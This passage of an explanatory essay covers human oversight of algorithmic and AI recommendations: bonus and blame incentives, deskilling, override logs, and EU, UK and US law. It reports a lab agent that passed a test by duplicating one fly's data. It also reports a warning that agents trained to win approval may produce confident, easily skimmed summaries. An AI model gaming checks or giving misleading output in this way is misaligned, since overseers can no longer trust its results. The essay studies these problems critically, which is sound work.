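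A better bonus scheme might cost much less than the table suggests, although the cost would still rise without limit as errors became rarer. Yin and colleagues prove that with a fixed bonus per right answer, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For payment rules of any kind that depend on accuracy, they prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, assuming workers value every extra dollar equally. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

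Workers also care about things other than pay. The lung radiologist who phoned a technician when the tool failed to load didn't do it for a bonus. Knowledge at Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone can't keep workers attentive when AI rarely fails, but a model in which workers care only about money and effort can't show that.

To get around the paradox, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately show the worker a wrong answer in a small share of cases and pay a bonus if the worker catches it. Suppose the employer plants errors in 5 percent of cases, a check catches 80 percent of them, and the bonus is $25. A check then earns the worker 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1 on average, which covers its cost no matter how rarely the software errs. The employer pays $1 per case plus the cost of preparing the errors, instead of $125 per case. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme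 only in simulations whose workers behaved as the model assumes. Still, airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake threats into x-rays.

Planted errors don't suit every job. The employer has to know the right answer, which rules out judgment calls such as how a farming cooperative should measure productivity. In a live medical case, someone would have to remove the error before it affected the patient. Planted errors also reward workers for checking the software's answer, but a call screener may contribute most by asking the caller another question.

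Alternatively, an employer can choose software whose weaknesses workers can predict, as Knowledge at Wharton recommends. Suppose the error rate is 1 percent overall, but all the mistakes fall in a recognizable tenth of cases. The error rate in that tenth is 10 percent, so the employer needs to offer only the $12.50 bonus there and nothing elsewhere, which costs about $1.25 per case averaged over all cases. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that knowing when to let AI take a task is a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output.

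### Who takes the blame

Fines would cost employers much less than bonuses. If the worker in the example had to pay $125 for each wrong answer, checking would be just as worthwhile, and a worker who always checked would pay only 25 cents per case on average. Employers can rarely fine their staff, but the threat of blame or dismissal has a similar effect and costs them little.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The worker shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

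Passi and Singh see this risk for people who use agents. A firm can put an employee "in charge" of an agent even though the agent's builder, vendor and default settings largely determine what it does. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt or stop a task. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

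Fear of blame can push a worker toward following the software or toward rejecting it. The earlier break-even formula for overrides shows which, once we put blame in place of harm. If *F* is the blame for following a wrong recommendation and *V* the blame for overriding a right one, overriding brings less expected blame when the worker's estimate *r* of the chance that the recommendation is wrong satisfies

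*r* > *V* / (*F* + *V*).

In an office that treats the software's answer as the safe choice, *V* might be four times *F*. The worker then overrides only when more than 80 percent sure that the software is wrong. If managers instead say after every failure that the worker should have caught it, *F* might be four times *V*, and the worker overrides when more than 20 percent sure. Workers who fear blame therefore make good decisions only if the blame for each kind of mistake is proportional to the harm it does.

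Child protection screeners probably don't get balanced feedback on their decisions. In Allegheny, they rarely learned what happened to a family unless a child died or nearly died. A screener who fears such a case has a reason to investigate whatever the score, and so to follow high scores and reject low ones. The bail judges in Albright's study, by contrast, had a reason to follow lenient recommendations, which protected them from blame if someone they released then committed a crime.

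Removing all blame could also make people careless. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports an experiment in which researchers described an AI to some managers as a tool and to others as an employee. The label hardly mattered for most managers. But among the roughly 23 percent whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organization charts, those given the "employee" label caught about 16 percent fewer errors. Wiles, one of the researchers, suggests that we treat a mistake in a spreadsheet as our own, but might blame the spreadsheet if we called it Steve. The effect appeared mainly in one subgroup and needs confirmation, but it suggests that employers should hold workers responsible for what they could reasonably have checked in the time they had.

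### Keeping the skill to disagree

Automation can also leave workers out of practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave an operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose skill, but they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need skill most. Mitchell and colleagues believe the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

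Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them manually, and that later operators would lack this experience. Similarly, the Allegheny screeners who saw the tool's faulty scores had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed.

Measured evidence of skill loss from AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, either in the three months before the centers introduced polyp-detecting software or in the three months after. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

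That rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). These doctors had each performed more than two thousand colonoscopies, so they had already learned to manage without help.

However, the study compared two periods without random assignment. The patients may have differed between them, or the rate may have been falling already. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that critics have disputed the causal interpretation and that the journal has published a correction.

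Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it is uncertain whether the fall reflects changes in the doctors' focus or gaze. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp might drop that habit within days, but could need months to rebuild a lost skill.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, offers a formula for how much hands-on work people need to stay skilled. Suppose skill decays at a rate *γ* when people merely approve the AI's work. When they engage with a case, they learn only if the AI fails, which happens with probability *π*, and *φ* measures how much they learn. Skill stays constant when gains and losses balance, which requires a share of engaged work equal to

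*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

As AI failures become rarer, *π* falls and the required share rises. In Bauer's illustration, the share is 75 percent for software development, where the AI fails in 30 percent of cases, and 92 percent for radiology, where it fails in 10 percent.

These figures are so high largely because the formula doesn't count practice on cases that the AI gets right. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided still gets practice, even if the AI's reading turns out to be the same. But the formula reflects a real difficulty, since people can learn to catch the AI's mistakes only by encountering some.

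The usual way to keep workers in practice is regular work without AI, which both Mitchell and colleagues and Wharton Human AI Research suggest. This may have a serious drawback, because patients examined without the software miss whatever benefit it offers. Where the evidence doesn't change between readings, as with a scan, a doctor can read it first and turn the software on afterward. The patient then gets both readings and the doctor keeps practicing, but this takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

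### Authority and a part in the design

Workers also need the power to act on a doubt. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say that an effective overseer needs control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, and suitable intentions. Amazon's warehouse workers often had the information but lacked the control. Passi and Singh want employers to decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest an output, and to count these actions as part of the job. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit personally from approving the output, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

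The authority to override a recommendation means little if using it harms a worker's career. Apart from any legal protection, an employer can promise not to hold good-faith overrides against workers, and can let someone other than the immediate manager hear disputes. The warehouse worker who had an hour's "break" corrected relied on a good relationship with management. A formal procedure would give the same chance to a colleague the managers dislike.

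A worker acting alone can contest a record but can seldom change the target behind it, whereas a union can negotiate the target or the caseload for everyone. In Germany, an employer generally needs the consent of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. The council can therefore bargain over a system before anyone has to work under it.

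Arora and Calegari (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Box* that workers and their representatives should take part when a firm specifies, buys and adapts algorithmic systems. One of their examples is a scheduling tool that minimizes labor costs. It won't give workers a stable income unless someone makes that one of its goals. If a manager overrides the tool to give one worker a better schedule this week, it will still make the same kind of schedule next week.

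Workers can also tell designers about conditions that affect nearly every case. Arora and Calegari describe Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which performed well in the laboratory but failed in clinics in Thailand. Its developers had assumed perfect lighting, sharp images and a stable internet connection. A nurse at one of those clinics could have quickly corrected these assumptions before the system rejected or misread any patient's photograph.

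Examples like this show how workers could help, but Arora and Calegari don't compare systems designed with and without workers. Workers' interests also differ from those of the people they serve. Screeners might reasonably ask for a tool that reduces their workload, which could mean closing more reports than is safe for children.

### What a log of disagreements can correct

Workers may have to correct the same mistake hundreds of times if nobody records why they override a recommendation. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples uses a model that predicts whether a nurse will stay for a year. Suppose also that last year its recruiters hired 50 nurses whom the model had recommended rejecting, and wrote down their reasons.

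| Recruiter's reason | Hired | Stayed a year |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant nursed as a volunteer during the gap | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| The applicant seemed enthusiastic | 20 | 9 (45%) |

Seventy-five percent of the nurses recommended by the software stayed. The volunteers stayed at about the same rate, so the designers were probably wrong to treat volunteer nursing as time away from the profession, and they can add a category for it. The enthusiastic applicants stayed at a much lower rate, so the recruiters should change their approach rather than have the software changed.

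Passi and Singh traced a case in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing whether agents could do routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The team's test accepted any answer close enough to the known result, and an agent passed.

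When the researchers reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had duplicated one fly's data to stand in for the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

The researchers had disagreed with a "pass" from their own test, and they could see from the record which assumption was wrong. They had assumed that a method was acceptable if its answer was close to the known result. A test that also required each fly's average would catch this shortcut. The researchers could act on the discovery more easily than most workers could, because they had designed the test themselves. A call screener's note, by contrast, has to reach a developer who may work for another organization.

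The fly case also shows why an employer should review some decisions on which the worker and the software agreed. A log of overrides contains only the mistakes that someone noticed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train an agent to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads well, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't show that this has happened.

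Reporting also takes time. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls doctors' reports of AI errors vital for safety monitoring, but says reporting must not add a significant burden. Doctors will probably give more honest answers on a form with one line for the reason than on one that takes ten minutes, because they can avoid a long form by agreeing with the software.

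### When the log becomes surveillance

A log that shows which recommendations fail also shows how each worker behaves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring whether a worker's reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether the worker disagrees less often as they tire. An employer could use these signs to decide when to offer a break. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Amazon's scanners already track items and workers.

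Using the log to judge workers would also make it less accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. If managers reward overrides, workers will find trivial things to override, and if managers punish overrides, workers will keep their doubts to themselves. A worker whose reviews seem too short can leave the file open for longer. The designers would then be correcting the software based on false information.

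An employer can reduce the risk by removing names before designers see the log and by agreeing with a union or works council that managers won't use the log in appraisals. However, removing names conflicts with paying people to catch planted errors, because the employer has to know who caught them. As a compromise, the employer can keep individual results only for planted errors and record real disagreements without names.

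### Which decisions justify the cost

Employers may object that all these conditions cost more than they save, and for many routine decisions they are probably right. Suppose software assigns 1,000 invoices to budget categories and gets 10 wrong, and each mistake costs $40 to fix later. A clerk paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes checking each invoice would take about 33 hours, at a cost of $1,000. If the clerk catches 8 of the mistakes, the company avoids $320 in later corrections.

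In such cases the company would do better to let the software decide and then check a small sample of its decisions. Having a clerk approve every invoice unread is the worst arrangement, because the company pays for a review that doesn't happen and the clerk may still get the blame.

Checking can become worthwhile when mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. If each wrong decision cost $5,000 instead of $40, the same $1,000 of checking would save $40,000. The case for checking is even stronger when the worker learns things that never reach the software, as a screener does by talking to a caller. It is weaker when the worker has no such information and often overrides correct answers, because then even a free check does harm.

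Employers may also leave out costs to other people. Suppose a wrongly refused loan costs a bank $200 in lost profit and the customer $3,000. A check costs $10 and prevents a wrong refusal in one case out of 100. It saves the bank $2 on average, so the bank has no financial reason to make it. But the check saves the bank and the customer a combined $32 on average, more than three times its cost.

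## What the law counts as meaningful human oversight

The law can require employers to check recommendations even when they have no financial reason to do so. Some laws order organizations to have a capable person oversee their software. Others restrict decisions that software makes alone, so an organization can avoid the restriction by involving a person. Both kinds of law have to settle how much that person must do, and an organization that only wants to avoid a restriction will want the law to require little.

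### When a score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must still let the person demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

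Under the 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision can be "solely" automated even if a person takes part in it. The person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who just clicks "reject" under every low score would not meet this test. An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view in 2023 in a case about Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic.

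The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA answered only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

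The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closes the gap by applying Article 22 to the company that makes the score.

It doesn't define "strongly". Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples buys its scores from an outside company, and its recruiters reject 95 of the 100 lowest-scoring nurses. The recruiters may be deferring to the scores, or they may be reading every application and mostly agreeing with the scores. Anthropic's researchers could test for deference by tossing a coin, but a data protection authority usually can't. The hospital could approximate this test by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores.

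### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers. It divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

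- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The third item could have some force. Allegheny County's public page presents a prediction that a court will remove a child from home as the likelihood of harm. A European provider that did the same would struggle to argue that it had enabled users to interpret the score correctly.

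Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, without requiring them to do it. The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

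Neither article mentions time. Even with full training, a stop button and written authority to override, the claims handler with 60 claims a day would leave 7 of the 15 doubtful claims unchecked. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes a manageable caseload. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources, which an employer would surely cite.

The AI Act expects providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. The 2025 paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't set the caseload. Awareness is also a weak remedy and hard to enforce, because even an employer that can prove it warned its staff can hardly show that they stayed aware of the danger when busy.

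These oversight duties do not bind employers yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include employment according to the National Law Review, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

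Systems already in use by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs a hiring model in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use it indefinitely without meeting Article 14.

The regulation also weakened a duty that already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must only take measures to help them develop that understanding. The stated reason is the burden on smaller companies.

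### Staff who override a platform's software

An overseer who fears dismissal may not use their power to override an algorithm. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses this problem more directly than the AI Act does. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organize work through apps.

Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions effectively. These people need competence, training and authority, including the authority to override those decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing this job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how its systems' decisions affect workers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

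Article 11 lets workers affected by the decisions ask for an explanation and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with the matter. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

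These are the strongest rules of their kind in Europe, but few workers can use them. The directive applies only to platforms, and its protection from dismissal covers the people a platform appoints as overseers. Warehouse workers like those at Amazon generally fall outside the directive. National governments could extend the rules to other employers, but Germany has no plans to do so, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

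The directive also depends on each country passing its own law by December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met that deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, on the eve of the deadline in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth is presumably Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists as a subject alongside those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

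A directive binds governments and doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. In most of the EU, a supervisor at a delivery platform who overrides the software can't yet rely on Article 10 against the employer, although national courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

Regulators have acted without the new rules. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. A fine of that size gives other platforms a strong reason to put a person into the process, but less reason to let that person spend half an hour on a case.

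### Human review after the decision

In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organizations to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. It also lets ministers specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

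The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, is more specific. Reviewers must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

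That standard is demanding, but the Act now lets organizations automate most significant decisions without a reviewer, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations that do so must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request, which means a person may become involved only after the decision has been made.

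Suppose the hospital receives 900 applications and its software rejects 800 of them. If 5 percent of the rejected applicants ask for a review, a recruiter has to read only 40 applications. The recruiter will probably read them more carefully than they would read 800, and will have each applicant's explanation of what the software got wrong. But nobody reads the other 760, and some of those applicants will have had a good case. Alkhatib and Bernstein's evidence that women are less likely to request exceptions suggests that women will also be less likely than men to ask for a review.

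### Laws for nurses in the United States

The United States has no general rule like Article 22, and its states are legislating one sector at a time. Khan (2026) surveys this legislation in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*. The weakest measures include a 2025 Virginia law that requires some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions, and bills that excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI once any person has reviewed the document. Khan warns that a quick glance can then serve as an "escape clause".

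California's privacy regulator has written a tighter definition, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet this test avoids certain duties to notify people and let them opt out.

Bills on nursing show that legislators can protect the same worker in quite different ways. Suppose software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recommends starting treatment at once. The nurse knows that the patient has just walked back from physical therapy, which would explain the patient's fast pulse, and wants to measure it again first. Khan, writing in August 2026, describes three bills relevant to this situation, none of which had become law by then.

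- The federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers override such software when, in their professional judgment, this is in the patient's best interest.
- California's AB 2575 would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.
- Illinois's SB 3702 would bar AI from performing certain nursing tasks, including assessments, care plans and decisions about triage or discharge.

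We can compare the first two using the earlier formula for blame. The nurse overrides when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds *V*/(*F* + *V*), where *F* is the blame for following bad advice and *V* is the blame for rejecting good advice. Suppose *F* and *V* both start at 1.

| Law | *F* | *V* | Nurse overrides when more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 1 | 1 | 50% sure |
| **Liability protection only** | 0.25 | 1 | 80% sure |
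| **Right to override only** | 1 | 0.25 | 20% sure |
| **Both** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% sure |

By itself, protection from liability makes it safer for nurses to follow bad advice, which gives them less reason to question it. A right to override has the opposite effect and could encourage needless overrides. Nurses also care about their patients, so fear of blame isn't all that affects their decisions, but a legislature that passed only one of these bills could shift their behavior in a direction it didn't intend.

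The Illinois approach avoids the question of overriding by giving the task to the nurse. But the problem from the SCHUFA case also arises here. If the screen shows "low priority" before the nurse has seen the patient, and the nurse confirms it, it isn't obvious whether the nurse or the algorithm performed the triage.

Two other California bills address deference more directly. SB 947 would allow employers to use algorithmic recommendations only to assist with decisions such as hiring and firing, and would require the human reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker. An early version of SB 1011, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept a system's recommendations. The ban would have helped the claims handler, but the legislature dropped it.

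Some states have already passed stronger rules. Washington requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, and Texas has prohibited using algorithms in such denials.

### What the regimes have in common

The table compares what the main rules give the person who reviews a recommendation, and whether they require anyone to check what that person does.

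| | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Protection | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR and 2018 guidelines** | Competence | Not mentioned | To change the decision | None | Organizations should record how far people take part |
| **AI Act, from December 2027** | Training, and a system they can interpret | Not mentioned | To override or stop | None for overriding | Automatic logs, kept for six months |
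| **Platform Work Directive** | Competence and training | Enough staff | To override | From dismissal and discipline | Evaluation every two years |
| **UK Act and guidance** | Competence | Not in the Act | To go against the recommendation | None | Reviewers must be able to show a genuine assessment |
| **California privacy rules** | Ability to interpret the output | Not mentioned | To change the decision | None | Reviewers must analyze the output |

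Every regime requires that the people overseeing an algorithm have authority, which costs an employer almost nothing to grant. Giving them enough time is expensive, and only the directive comes close to requiring it. Protection for people who override the algorithm is just as rare.

The rules also mostly describe the reviewer rather than the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sets a higher standard in its 2025 paper, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. By that standard, the bail judges who did worse than the algorithm did not provide meaningful oversight, although they had all the authority and training any of these laws could require.

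The EDPS describes two cases in which formal authority achieved little. In one, Poland's job centers used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

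Australia's Robodebt program compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices. Management's targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly.

Reviewers may also use their authority for the wrong purpose. The EDPS cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. A rejected applicant can't rely on a reviewer who does this, however much authority the reviewer has.

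The EDPS recommends regular outside audits to find out what reviewers really do. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. As with the recruiters, the number alone doesn't prove deference. For such cases, the EDPS suggests a cautious default of treating a system that people rely on heavily as if it were running on its own.

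### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that their problem is more basic than poor drafting, because they depend on abilities people don't have. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. But people follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and neither explanations nor instructions to use judgment reliably prevent this.

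On this view, the rules fail to help and also do harm. They give the public a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool and answer every criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It reasoned in part that judges would keep their discretion and receive written warnings about the program's limits. If judges can't use such warnings to correct a score, their discretion made a questionable tool acceptable without making it safer.

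Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that experiments support its proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. If people proved unable to catch the tool's mistakes, the agency couldn't cite their presence as a safeguard.

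Such a test is practical in at least some jobs. Judging one worker's overrides can take about 100 cases with known outcomes, but an agency doesn't need to judge individuals, so it could get enough cases by pooling 10 overrides from each of 20 workers. As the child protection studies showed, it is harder to find outcomes that the decisions don't influence.

The evidence since 2022 partly supports Green. The bail judges and the analysts in Anthropic's trial behaved much as the critique predicts. But Allegheny's screeners mostly didn't follow scores that were wrongly low, and the workers in *Better Together?* made better use of other information once they had a score. Green's proposal requires only that nobody assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which fits the evidence better than the general claim that they can't.

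A second reply is that people do more than catch mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and being someone to hold accountable. A nurse who rarely improves on a triage score may still be the right person to explain the wait to a frightened patient. This is a fair objection to judging every reviewer by accuracy, but a rule that asks for "meaningful" involvement still needs to state what the involvement is for, because otherwise nobody can test whether a reviewer has fulfilled their role.

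Johann Laux accepts that overseers will fail and proposes planning for it. In the EDPS's summary, organizations would justify their systems in detailed reports, rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, publish tests of how well oversight works, and answer to courts. Most of this is compatible with Green's proposal, but Laux relies more on continuing checks than on a single approval. One weakness is that a panel drawn from an organization with biased norms can share the bias.

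Green's proposal is also lenient on current practice. While an agency gathers evidence, its staff keep making decisions without the tool, and nobody has required proof that they decide well. A fair test would compare the proposed arrangement with current practice rather than perfection. The test would also need to be repeated, because the model will change and staff who learned the job without it will leave.

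Private employers are another difficulty because they have no public to approve their plans. The closest equivalent is a German works council, whose consent can depend on evidence that oversight works. The EDPS agrees with Green on the main point. It wants public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says that human reviewers can't repair an inherently flawed system.

### Room for the affected person to question

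Nearly all of these rules and criticisms concern the person operating the software. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the focus should be on the person whose life the decision changes rather than on the professional. Even when a judge or recruiter exercises sound judgment, the defendant or applicant may have no opportunity to understand, question or reshape the decision.

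The GDPR, the UK Act and the Platform Work Directive give people rights to contest algorithmic decisions that affect them, and the EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025 it ruled for an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and the formula alone would not have been enough.

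Workers who contest algorithmic decisions can correct mistakes that reviewers inside the company miss. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers later cleared their names. They knew what had happened on the job, which the company's staff did not, and they had a stronger reason to use that knowledge than any employee on a bonus.

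But an appeal comes after the harm, and a driver without income may not be able to wait two weeks for a reply. Appealing also takes time and confidence, which some workers have less of than others. If employers came to rely on appeals to find their software's mistakes, they would be shifting the work of checking to the people least able to do it.

Ji's main objection is that contestation also starts too late, after the institution has decided what counts as merit, need or risk, so the person appealing can argue only about their place on that scale. A nurse can show the hospital that it recorded a reason for leaving incorrectly, but has no obvious way to object that it should be looking for skill rather than for people who will stay a year. Ji thinks people need to be able to question such aims, and that disadvantaged people need this most because they are least able to recover from following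 bad guidance.

The argument is philosophical, and Ji's examples are mostly choices about a career or a direction in life, where the person is still working out what they want. It applies less well to a disputed credit record, where the applicant already knows they want the bank to get the facts right. Also, not every applicant can renegotiate a hospital's hiring policy.

Groups can sometimes challenge a general rule when an individual could only win an exception. In 2020, in a case brought by Italian unions, a court in Bologna found Deliveroo's system discriminatory. The system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rider who appealed alone might have persuaded a manager to excuse one absence, but the unions challenged the practice of treating all absences the same.
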